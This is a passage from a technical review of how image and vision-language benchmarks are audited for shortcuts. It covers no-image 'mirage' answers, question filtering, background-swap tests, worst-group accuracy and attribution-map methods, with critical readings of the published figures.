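| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 39.9 | 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 18.6 | 22.1 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 36.7 | 23.2 |

All nine no-image accuracies are well above chance (25 percent for MMMU-Pro in this format and about 20 percent for the other two), so textual cues, prior knowledge or contamination clearly help the models a lot. The prompts also named the benchmark, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's no-image accuracy on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. This suggests that the model had learned something about these benchmarks in training.

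But the mirage score exaggerates the problem because it doesn't correct for chance. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about medical scans. A model that gets 80 percent right with the scan and 50 percent without it, by guessing, has a mirage score of 62.5 percent, even though it got no useful information from the text. After adjusting for chance, its scores would be 0.6 with the scan and 0 without it. GPT-5.1's mirage score on MMMU-Pro is 63 percent, or 45 percent after adjusting for chance.

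Asadi and colleagues also state that no-image accuracy exceeded the gain from adding images for every model and benchmark. On a yes/no test, this is true of almost any model that guesses at random without the image, since it scores about 50% and can gain at most about 50 points. The claim doesn't match the counts in the table for Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, perhaps because the counts come from a separate run. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest accuracy with images on all three benchmarks and the lowest without them, so its lead over the other two models comes from the images.

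The wording of the prompt also matters. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2. The researchers suggest that a model which behaves as if it had an image can use hidden patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. However, the extra instruction also asked the model to give a reason for its choice, and may simply have made it more cautious. Either way, an audit that uses only the guessing prompt can underestimate how well a model can answer from the text alone, so it is safer to run both prompts and report the higher score.

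### Removing every question that a model can answer blind

The last column of the table comes from B-Clean, a method that Asadi and colleagues propose for comparing models fairly. It removes every question that at least one of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This left 23 to 26 percent of the questions in each benchmark.

Many of the removed questions may have been sound. If three models guess independently on a four-option question, at least one is right with probability 1 − 0.75³ = 0.58, so the method would discard 58 percent of a test with no cues. With five options, it would discard 49 percent. Running each model several times with the options in different orders, and removing only the questions it gets right repeatedly, would reduce this loss.

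The filter also removes easy questions, so the lower accuracy on the remaining questions doesn't measure how much the original scores depended on shortcuts. On MicroVQA, the three models scored close to chance even with the images. The remaining questions may require unusually close inspection, but some may have wrong answer keys. A model with good knowledge will rarely choose an answer wrongly marked correct, so the filter tends to keep these questions.

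Asadi and colleagues report that cleaning changed the ranking of the models on two of the three benchmarks. Both times, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places, and their scores on the cleaned tests differed by at most 2 points. With about 430 and 510 questions left, the margin of error for each score is more than 4 points. Gemini 3 Pro remained first on all three. The researchers caution that the cleaned scores are valid only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. Brown and colleagues compared their results for VSI-Bench with the results of removing questions at random, but Asadi and colleagues did not make this comparison.

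### Looking for mirages inside the model

The missing-image tests don't show whether a model also ignores images it does receive. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output.

They first needed examples of answers that did and did not rely on the image. They called an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and not mirage-like if its response without the image was that it couldn't answer. So that the topic wouldn't reveal the label, they had another model reword each question four times. They then looked for cases where, for the same image, one wording led to a mirage-like answer and another did not.

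A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, then classified each answer as one of the two kinds while the model had the image. The table compares the probe with a classifier given only the words of the answers. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Model | Benchmark | Probe on activations (%) | Classifier on words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD | 75.0 | 61.9 |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MMMU-Pro | 65.0 | 57.7 |
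| Ovis2.5-2B | MedXpertQA | 68.0 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VQA-RAD | 72.0 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MMMU-Pro | 57.8 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MedXpertQA | 57.2 | 45.5 |

Ben-Levi and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a signal that the words do not. The evidence is strongest for VQA-RAD. On the other datasets, some differences are only a few points, and each test set had at most 100 examples. Another probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, reached 97 percent for Ovis on VQA-RAD. However, they had also defined the labels by comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image, which makes this result less impressive.

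They suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text and doesn't use visual information at all. In the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there, which they call a spurious image. To see which kind a benchmark encourages, they measured how much the question alone raises the model's probability for the right answer *a*:

PHI = log *p*(*a* | question) − log *p*(*a* | "What is the answer?")

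Ovis's average Prior Harnessing Index (PHI) was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. The negative value means that, on average, the text of a VQA-RAD question made the right answer less probable, yet Ovis gave many mirage-like answers on that benchmark. Ben-Levi and colleagues take this as a sign of spurious images.

The distinction would matter for repairs, since removing textual cues from a test could only prevent the first kind. But a misleading prior can lead a model to give the same wrong answer with and without the image, without imagining anything. A model that correctly guesses that a scan is normal without the image, and is then shown the normal scan, also gives a mirage-like answer, even if it based its second answer on the image. The researchers present the two kinds as a hypothesis and say that testing it would require changing the activations and observing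 the effect.

### Tests that reward a model for declining

Some benchmarks test whether models decline questions that an image cannot answer, but these benchmarks can have shortcuts too. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) trained a small classifier on the internal activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to predict whether a question was answerable from the question and its options, without the image. The classifier's accuracy was 90 percent on MM-UPD, 69 percent on TUBench and 54 percent on UNK-VQA. A model could therefore do well on MM-UPD by recognising the kind of question that tends to be unanswerable.

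The classifier scored 48 percent on their own benchmark, VAD-R, which is about the same as guessing, since half of the questions are unanswerable. They had built VAD-R by removing questions that a similar classifier could predict from the same model's activations. The low score shows that the filter worked against that classifier, but a different model might still find cues, as GPT-5.6 did in the judges' exam, which had been filtered with a weaker model.

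He and Chen also found that the result depends on how the question is asked. When eight open models received only the image and the question, they declined an average of 11 percent of the unanswerable questions. When asked whether each question was answerable, they recognised 78 percent as unanswerable. A model's failure to mention missing evidence is therefore only a weak sign that it cannot detect the problem, and a test that offers "unanswerable" as an option is easier than one that requires the model to decline unprompted.

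The image alone can also reveal the label, and a test that removes the image cannot detect this. TUBench includes some unanswerable questions created by blanking out cells in a picture of a table. A classifier that saw only the pictures identified the label correctly in more than 99 percent of the items in one category.

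## Testing whether object recognition depends on the background

A model that fails without the image needs the image, but it may not need the part that shows the object. The place shown in the background often predicts which objects are there.

### How photographs tie objects to places

Most photographs of cows also show grass. Training adjusts a classifier's parameters to reduce its errors on labelled photographs, and nothing in that procedure separates the pixels of the cow from those of the grass. If green at the bottom of the picture helps to tell cows from camels, the classifier is likely to use it.

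Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how well the background alone predicts an object's class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was long the standard benchmark for image classifiers. They grouped part of it into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, and called the result ImageNet-9. Then they removed the objects and trained classifiers on what remained. These classifiers got about 40 to 50 percent of the object-free test images right, compared with 11 percent for guessing.

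Testing a model on images with the object removed is a partial-input test, like the hypothesis-only baseline. These images can still contain information about the object, because the filled-in area can reveal its size. A classifier trained only on cut-out objects against black, with no real backgrounds, still classified about 23 percent of the object-free images correctly.

The test also shows only that the cue is present. Classifiers trained on all of ImageNet, with the objects in place, got just 12 to 21 percent of the object-free images right. To measure how much a model relies on the background when the object is visible, an evaluator has to change the background and keep the object.

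### New locations

The simplest way to change the background is to test on images from places that are absent from the training data. Beery and colleagues used wildlife cameras for this because a fixed camera takes every picture against nearly the same background. Each site also has its own mix of species, so a classifier could learn to associate a particular bush with coyotes.

The researchers chose 20 sites in the American Southwest, with 57,868 images and 15 classes of animal. They reserved nine randomly chosen sites for testing and one for validation. At the other ten, they trained on images from even days and tested on images from odd days. They alternated days because splitting at a single date had made the test harder, as vegetation and species changed with the seasons. Staying within one region kept the species the same. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera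 Trap Image Review*, note that images from a new region can contain unfamiliar species as well as unfamiliar scenery, so a classifier's low score there has at least two possible causes.

The error rate was about twice as high at new sites. To see how much of the increase came from the background, the researchers trained another classifier on images cropped to a box around the animal.

| Input | Error at familiar sites (%) | Error at new sites (%) | Increase (points) | Ratio |
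|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1 | 41.0 | 22.0 | 2.2 |
| Animal cropped out | 8.1 | 19.6 | 11.4 | 2.4 |

With cropped images, the error rate rose by half as many percentage points at new sites, but it still more than doubled. Scenery is therefore unlikely to be the only cause. Differences in lighting and cameras may also matter, and the cropped images still include some background. The experiment is good evidence that the classifier did poorly at new sites, but weaker evidence about why. The 23,275 test images from new sites come from only nine places, so the error rate at another site is less certain than one might expect from the number of images.

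These images are still in use. *WildIng* (2026) tests a wildlife model on them and on images from the Serengeti, and lists their other difficulties: poor light, motion blur, and animals half hidden by plants or too close to the lens.

### Swapped backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues kept the object constant and changed only what was behind it.

1. They cut out the object with a program that traces its outline, and discarded bad cut-outs from the test set by hand.
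2. They filled the hole in the remaining background by tiling it with a strip from the same picture. They avoided neural networks that invent the missing part, because such a network might have learned to fill a gap in a flower with an insect.
3. They pasted each object onto a background from another image of the same class (a set they call Mixed-Same) and onto one from a randomly chosen class (Mixed-Rand).
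4. They scored each classifier on both sets and subtracted:

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Both sets are made by the same kind of cutting and pasting, so any harm from rough edges should largely cancel out when the two are compared. Results from training ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on two different datasets show why this control matters.

| Training data | Original images (%) | Same-class background (%) | Random background (%) | Drop from original to random | Background gap |
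|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 19.9 | 6.0 |
| The nine classes only | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 20.7 | 14.3 |

The model trained on all of ImageNet lost 13.9 points even when the new background suited the object, so most of its drop on random backgrounds came from the editing or from the loss of the particular original scene. Comparing only the original images with the random backgrounds would hide this and make the two models seem equally dependent on backgrounds. Across all the classifiers that Xiao and colleagues tested, the background gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 after training on the nine classes. They tested whether the number of classes or the amount of data caused the difference, but neither explained much of it.

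A random background sometimes helps the model because it happens to come from the correct class. When every background came from a wrong class, the accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained on nine classes fell a little further, to 71.2 percent.

Two other figures from the paper need more caution. For 87.5 percent of the objects, at least one background made a classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst case over a large pool of backgrounds, and a larger pool could only raise the figure. The paper also reports that about 35 percent of images "require" their background, meaning that a classifier was right on the original and wrong on the random background. That classifier's accuracy fell from 86 to 74 percent even when the new background came from the same class, so some of the 35 percent must be due to editing.

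### Crossed groups and worst-group accuracy

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a dataset in which they controlled how often the background matched the bird. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull, or a landbird. In the training data, 95 percent of each type appear on their usual background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land.

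Crossing the two labels with the two backgrounds gives four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four accuracies:

worst-group accuracy = min over label *y* and background *a* of accuracy(*y*, *a*)

Suppose 950 of 1,000 birds are on their usual background. The table compares a rule that uses only the background with a model that ignores the background and recognises the bird 90 percent of the time.

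| Group | Birds | Background rule: number right | Bird model: number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 190 | 190 | 171 |
| Waterbirds on land | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Landbirds on land | 760 | 760 | 684 |
| Landbirds on water | 40 | 0 | 36 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 900 |

The background rule has a higher average accuracy than the other model, 95 percent compared with 90, although it uses no information about the birds themselves. Its worst-group accuracy is 0 percent, compared with 90 percent for the other model.

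Real classifiers came close to this. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in several ways:

| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Until it fit the training data perfectly | 97.3 | 60.0 |
| With a strong penalty on large weights | 95.7 | 21.3 |
| One pass through the data | 93.8 | 6.7 |
| Strong penalty, minimising the error of the worst group | 96.6 | 84.6 |

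The averages differ by at most 3.5 points, and the worst-group accuracies by as much as 78 points. After one pass through the data, the classifier scored almost exactly as the background rule would. In the last row, the same kind of network, tested on the same pictures, got 84.6 percent of the worst group right, so most of those birds were recognisable and the low scores can't be blamed on unclear pictures.

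In the test set, half of each bird type is on each background, so that there are enough rare combinations to measure. The background rule would score 50 percent on a simple average over these images. For the published averages, Sagawa and colleagues reweighted the four accuracies to match the training data, which brings that rule back to 95 percent. An evaluator who compares averages from different papers should check which kind each paper reports.

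The method works for any cue that someone can label. The researchers also divided MultiNLI by label and by whether the hypothesis contained a negation word. BERT's accuracy was 82.5 percent on average and 65.7 percent in its worst group.

A low worst-group score can have causes other than reliance on the background. The lowest of several uncertain measurements tends to be too low. If a model's true accuracy were 90 percent in each of four groups of 50 birds, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 86 percent. One type of bird may also be harder to recognize than the other. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports results in all four groups for CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. CLIP correctly classified 88.3 percent of waterbirds on water and 70.1 percent on land, compared with 90.5 percent of landbirds on water and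 99.1 percent on land. The background clearly matters, since both types did worse on the unusual one. But accuracy averaged over the two backgrounds was 79 percent for waterbirds and 95 percent for landbirds, so the type of bird contributed about as much as the background to the low worst-group score.

Some of that may be due to errors in the dataset. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) mentions a known error in Waterbirds, which labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. A model that classifies these species correctly is marked wrong.

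Researchers have also tested models with conflicting cues within the object. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) describe images that combine the shape of one thing with the surface of another. Given a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, a ResNet-50 assigned "Indian elephant" a probability of 64 percent, and "cat" was not among its top three answers. People mostly classify such images by shape. The same network learned to do so too when trained on a version of ImageNet with altered surface styles, so its preference for texture came at least partly from the data. Unlike the background, texture is part of the object, so whether relying on it is a fault depends even more on the purpose of the test.

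### Image classifiers in 2026

The classifiers in these experiments are old, but newer ones still lose accuracy on unusual backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models on objects whose backgrounds ranged from closely related to completely unrelated. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and pasted in objects from 918 classes.

To measure how related two classes are, they used the final layer of ten trained classifiers, which holds a list of numbers (a vector) *u* for each class. The distance between classes *i* and *j* in one classifier is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

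*D*(*i*, *j*) = 1 − (*u*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ) / (|*u*ᵢ| |*u*ⱼ|)

The researchers put the ten sets of distances on a common scale and averaged them. For each background, they could then rank all other classes by distance from the object originally in it.

Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the least related pairs of object and background than for the most closely related. The decline appeared in all 35 models and remained after the researchers controlled for the object's size and position and for the particular object and background. In a separate sample of 30,000 images, they also controlled for visible edges around the cut-out. Like the background gap, this decline was measured only between pasted images.

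The decline depends on how one measures distance. It also appeared with distances from three independently trained image models, which makes it less likely that the researchers had built it into their scale. But distances based on a dictionary of word meanings or on CLIP's text model gave differently shaped curves. For a minority of backgrounds, more often indoor or other human settings, accuracy rose as the object became less related to them. Unusual backgrounds therefore don't all have the same effect, and a result for animals in nature may not hold for objects in kitchens.

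Bersch and colleagues removed the objects from images and used a neural network, supervised by people, to fill the holes. Six representative models still named the right class, out of 1,000, 13.3 percent of the time. Some of that 13.3 percent could come from hints that the network added when filling the holes, a method Xiao and colleagues had avoided.

ImageNet-9 is also still used. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports that three recent image encoders, networks that turn a picture into numbers for other models to use, lost 17 to 19 points on random backgrounds, apparently relative to the original images. The two ResNet-50 models show that such figures can hide large differences in the background gap, so the new method's lead of about one point is by itself little evidence about its reliance on backgrounds.

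### CLIP and animals in unusual settings

Pasted images always look a little artificial. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, used real photographs instead. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then selected the animals for which the accuracy of one version of CLIP varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put the photographs from its highest-accuracy background in the easy group and those from its lowest-accuracy background in the hard group. The resulting test, CounterAnimal, has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The CLIP model used for the selection recognised 97.6 percent of polar bears on snow and 70.9 percent on grass.

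| Model | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M data (used to build the test) | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI data | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI data | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp data | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L trained on ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

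The model used to choose the groups has the largest drop, as expected, because picking the best and worst backgrounds for a model also selects for chance variation in its results. The drops for the other models are more informative. They are smaller for larger models and for models trained on carefully filtered data such as DataComp, but more training data does not reliably reduce them.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that models trained on ImageNet are more robust than CLIP on this test. The difference shrinks to 5 points in one case (15.1 and 10.0) and less than 2 in another (9.4 and 7.7) when the models compared have similar scores on the easy photographs. The test contains only settings that were hard for a CLIP model, which puts other CLIP models at a disadvantage. The researchers chose this design to find the cues that CLIP learns, but it can't show which family is more robust in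 general. *From What to How* (2025) used a different method and found CLIP more robust to misleading visual cues than simple linear classifiers.

A more basic problem with real photographs is that the animal changes along with the background. CounterAnimal compares flamingos in water with flamingos against the sky, and vultures against the sky with vultures in trees. The birds in the sky are presumably flying, so their shape is different. Dung beetles in someone's hand may appear at a different size from those on the ground.

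Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, estimated how many of CLIP's errors come from the background. They blocked groups of image regions one at a time and measured how much this weakened the match between the picture and the label CLIP had chosen. If the important regions lay mostly in the background, they counted the error as background-driven. CLIP got 32.1 percent of the easy photographs and 46.6 percent of the hard ones wrong. They attributed 6.2 percent to the background for the easy photographs and 7.3 percent for the hard ones. If those are shares of the errors, background errors affected 2.0 percent of the easy photographs and 3.4 percent of the hard ones, which accounts for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. If they are shares of all photographs, background errors account for 1.1 points. Most of the other errors were confusions between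 animals that look alike, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

This method probably underestimates the background's influence. A model can rely mainly on the animal and still use the background to choose between two similar species, and the method would count a mistake there as an error about the animal. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) supports the same conclusion with a more direct check. It isolated the object, which should close the gap if the background caused it. For two strong CLIP models the gap hardly changed, staying at around 10 and 6 points. CounterAnimal's drops are therefore a poor measure of background reliance, at least for those models.

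Agarwal and colleagues built a test called COVAR by using an image generator to place objects from 33 classes in 20 settings each. CLIP's accuracy on these images was on average 23.8 points lower than on the original photographs. Some classes showed almost no drop, while others dropped by more than 50 points. This comparison again lacks a same-background control, and the generator may change the object when it redraws the scene.

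### Vision-language models and SpuriVerse

Answering questions about an image is harder for a model than naming one object, and misleading cues can take more forms. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started from real errors instead of choosing the cues in advance.

1. They ran GPT-4o on 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four image benchmarks and kept the 11,225 it got wrong.
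2. GPT-4o itself picked out 1,717 errors that a misleading cue might explain, and people accepted 194 of them. In one, an umbrella could suggest rain in a sunny scene.
3. For each accepted error, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same right answer, one with the cue and one without it.
4. An image generator made ten pictures from each description.
5. The researchers kept an error if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max did at least 30 points worse on the pictures with the cue.

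This left 124 cues, each with the original question and ten generated ones. Only some of the cues are backgrounds, such as a lake that leads a model to assume a person near it is wet. Objects that often occur together make up 33 percent of the cues, and large or striking objects that draw attention away from the right one make up 37 percent.

The last step is useful because it compares pictures with and without the cue, but ten pictures is a small sample. If a model has a 50 percent chance of getting each picture right, with or without the cue, there is a 13 percent chance of a difference of at least three pictures in the expected direction. With three models that make independent errors, the chance that at least one shows such a difference is 1 − 0.87³, or about 34 percent. Some of the 124 cues may therefore have little effect.

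The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the fifteen models, with random questions from the same four benchmarks for comparison.

| Model | Original questions with a cue | Generated pictures with a cue | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
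| Guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

No model did better on the original questions than the roughly 41 percent expected from guessing, so the models must have favored particular wrong answers, often the same ones as GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference in scores between the original and random questions to the misleading cues. But GPT-4o got all the original questions wrong and gets about 80 percent of the random ones right, so the originals would be harder even without a cue. A fairer comparison would have used other questions that GPT-4o got wrong but that had no misleading cue.

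When the researchers told GPT-4o in the prompt to look for misleading features before answering, its accuracy on the original questions rose from 16 to 42 percent, and on random questions it fell only from 80 to 79. Further training had larger effects on both. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated pictures for some of the cues raised its accuracy on original questions with other cues from 35 to 78 percent, but lowered its accuracy on random questions from 81 to 67. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had needed its shortcuts to do well on ordinary questions. It may instead have learned a new shortcut, since the most obvious answer was usually wrong in its training examples.

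All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have replaced them. Results for two open models in *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) suggest that a background can help one model recognize objects and hinder another. LLaVA named 62 percent of objects correctly in the full scene and 71 percent with the background masked, while InternVL named more objects correctly with the background visible.

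### When the background is legitimate evidence

A drop in accuracy on strange backgrounds might result from a sensible strategy, because the background often helps identify an object. A brown shape in a field is probably a cow, and a model that ignored the field would make more mistakes on ordinary images. Xiao and colleagues point out that people also use the background, and may need to when an object is blurred or distorted.

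How much weight the background deserves depends on how clearly the bird can be seen. Suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, that 95 percent of each are on their usual background, and that the bird's appearance is independent of the background within each type. Water then favours a waterbird by 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. If a blurred outline favours a landbird by 2 to 1, the combined odds are 19 to 2 for a waterbird, so the background should determine the answer. If a clear view favours a landbird by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds are 1,000 to 19, or about 53 to 1, for a landbird, so the background should not change the answer.

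If a model uses context sensibly, the background should therefore change its answers mostly when the object is hard to see. If the background also changes a model's answers about large, clear objects, the model is giving the background too much weight. Xiao and colleagues think their classifiers do this, because people can recognise the objects in most ImageNet photographs, but the researchers did not test people on the edited images.

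Whether a model should use context, even sensibly, depends on what the score is meant to measure. Biologists who will keep using the same ten cameras benefit from a classifier that has learned which animals visit each one. If they plan to install new cameras, those associations are useless or harmful, and the relevant figure is the 41 percent error rate. A benchmark meant to measure whether a model recognises cows should count a cow on a beach as a cow. The background is a legitimate cue in the first case, but a model that depends on it in the other two is using a shortcut. Yang and colleagues make a similar distinction when they describe their cues as often relevant but not generally reliable.

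### Isolating the effect of the background

To attribute a model's errors to the background, an auditor has to rule out other causes, such as cut edges, small objects and rare poses. The most practical way is to paste the same cut-out object onto several different backgrounds.

1. Choose objects that people can name with the background blacked out. Errors on these are hard to excuse by poor visibility.

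2. Paste each object back into its own scene, into scenes from other images of the same class, and into scenes from other classes. Keep its size and position the same. The pose is then the same as well, because it is the same picture of the object.

3. Compare the original photograph with the object pasted back into its own scene to estimate the harm from editing. Then subtract the accuracy on other-class scenes from the accuracy on same-class scenes to get the background gap.

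4. Look at the wrong answers. A model that relies on the background should often name something that belongs in the new scene. If its errors are mostly similar-looking animals whatever the scene, the object is probably just hard to identify.

5. Count objects in pairs to get the margin of error. Suppose that a model gets 150 of 1,000 objects right only on the same-class background and 50 right only on the other one. The gap is (150 − 50) / 1,000 = 10 points. Its standard error is √(200 − 100²/1,000) / 1,000, or 1.4 points, so the 95 percent margin is about 2.7 points either way.

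6. Add real photographs, since a model may treat all pasted images strangely. Match the easy and hard ones for the size and pose of the object as closely as possible, and score them again with the background masked. If the difference between them remains, as it did for the two strong CLIP models, the background is not the main cause.

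## Finding cues that nobody has listed in advance

Swapping the backgrounds of images can show that a model relies on them, but only if someone already suspects the background. Unknown cues are easier to find in text, because an auditor can count how often every word appears with each label. A photograph has no ready-made units to count, and nobody may think to check for a small caption in one corner.

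### Maps of what influenced a decision

An attribution map marks the parts of an input that most influenced a model's output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used method for making these maps. For an image, LIME has five steps.

1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
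3. Run the model on every copy and record the probability it gives to the class in question.
4. Fit a simple formula that adds up one weight for each visible patch, and let the copies that most resemble the original count the most.
5. Show the patches with the largest positive weights.

Suppose an image has only two patches, an animal and some snow. A model gives "wolf" a probability of 0.95 when both are visible, 0.90 with only the snow, 0.15 with only the animal and 0.10 with neither. The formula 0.10 + 0.05 × animal + 0.80 × snow fits all four results, so the map highlights the snow.

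The example resembles a well-known classifier that used snow to distinguish wolves from huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained it badly, using 20 photographs in which snow appeared behind every wolf and no husky. On another 60 photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the image.

They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the other two misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the snow. After seeing attribution maps for the same ten images, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

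The maps probably helped, but the same students answered the same questions twice, and some may have noticed the snow only on the second look. The cue was also large, easy to name and almost the only thing the classifier used. The experiment does not measure how often ordinary classifiers rely on snow.

LIME also can't reveal a cue that is spread across the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The brown tint is in every patch, so greying out some patches doesn't isolate it.

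### A source tag on horse pictures

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports a cue that nobody had planted. The paper examines a neural network and an older kind of model based on Fisher vectors. Both classifiers were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs, and had excellent test scores.

Their maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the model's output score and passes it backwards through the layers. Each layer divides the score among its inputs until every pixel *p* has a share *R*ₚ, and the shares add up to the original score:

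Σ *R*ₚ = *f*(*x*)

For some horse pictures, the neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's map highlighted the bottom left corner. That corner contained a source tag, a line of text that appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers cut out the tag, the older model's score for "horse" fell sharply. When they added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

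The chance of finding a cue by looking at individual maps depends on how common the cue is. Someone who looks at maps for ten random horse pictures has an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of seeing a tag that appears in a fifth of all the horse pictures. For a cue in 1 percent of the pictures, the chance is about 10 percent.

Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which makes a map for every picture of a class and sorts similar maps into groups. For the older model's horse pictures, it found four groups, in which the maps highlighted:

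- a horse and rider;
- the source tag in upright pictures;
- the source tag in wide pictures;
- hurdles and other things that go with riding.

SpRAy also found that the neural network used a cue the researchers had missed when they inspected its maps by hand. The network accepted only square images, so other shapes needed padding at the edges. In aeroplane images, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected its output.

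A person still has to work out what the maps in each group have in common and whether it is a fault. A hurdle, for example, is a shortcut if the task is to recognise horses, but reasonable evidence if the task is to sort sports photographs. Grouping may also miss a cue that affects every picture of a class in the same way, because the maps would all look alike.

### How maps can mislead

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether maps reveal unknown cues. The researchers trained classifiers on images to which they had added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In one dataset, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding a cue moved more than 85 percent of other images into the class associated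 with that cue, and as normal if every cue moved fewer than 10 percent.

The researchers compared the maps from four methods with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The similarity score is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for two random ones. On the hand X-rays, maps from faulty classifiers scored between 0.65 and 0.81. Maps from normal classifiers, which did not rely on the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on X-rays with the same tag. A highlighted tag is therefore only weak evidence that a model uses it. When the cue was the blurred background, all four methods struggled even though the researchers knew what to look for.

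An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may also happen to inspect only X-rays without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of faulty and normal classifiers on such X-rays and concluded that the maps gave no clear warning. For three of the four methods, however, the similarity between the two sets of maps was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the paper's own scale. An auditor still could not take such a difference as a sign of a fault, because two normal classifiers might also produce rather different maps.

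The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't use it) to 5 (definitely use it). Among people who had not been told about possible cues, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 3 with attribution maps and 4 without any explanation. For a normal classifier, it was 4 in both cases. The maps seem to have made people slightly more doubtful of the faulty classifier, but not enough to reject it.

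People who used attribution maps gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3, whether or not they knew about the possible cues. The only group that gave it a median of 2 knew about the possible cues and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues.

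### Data from another source

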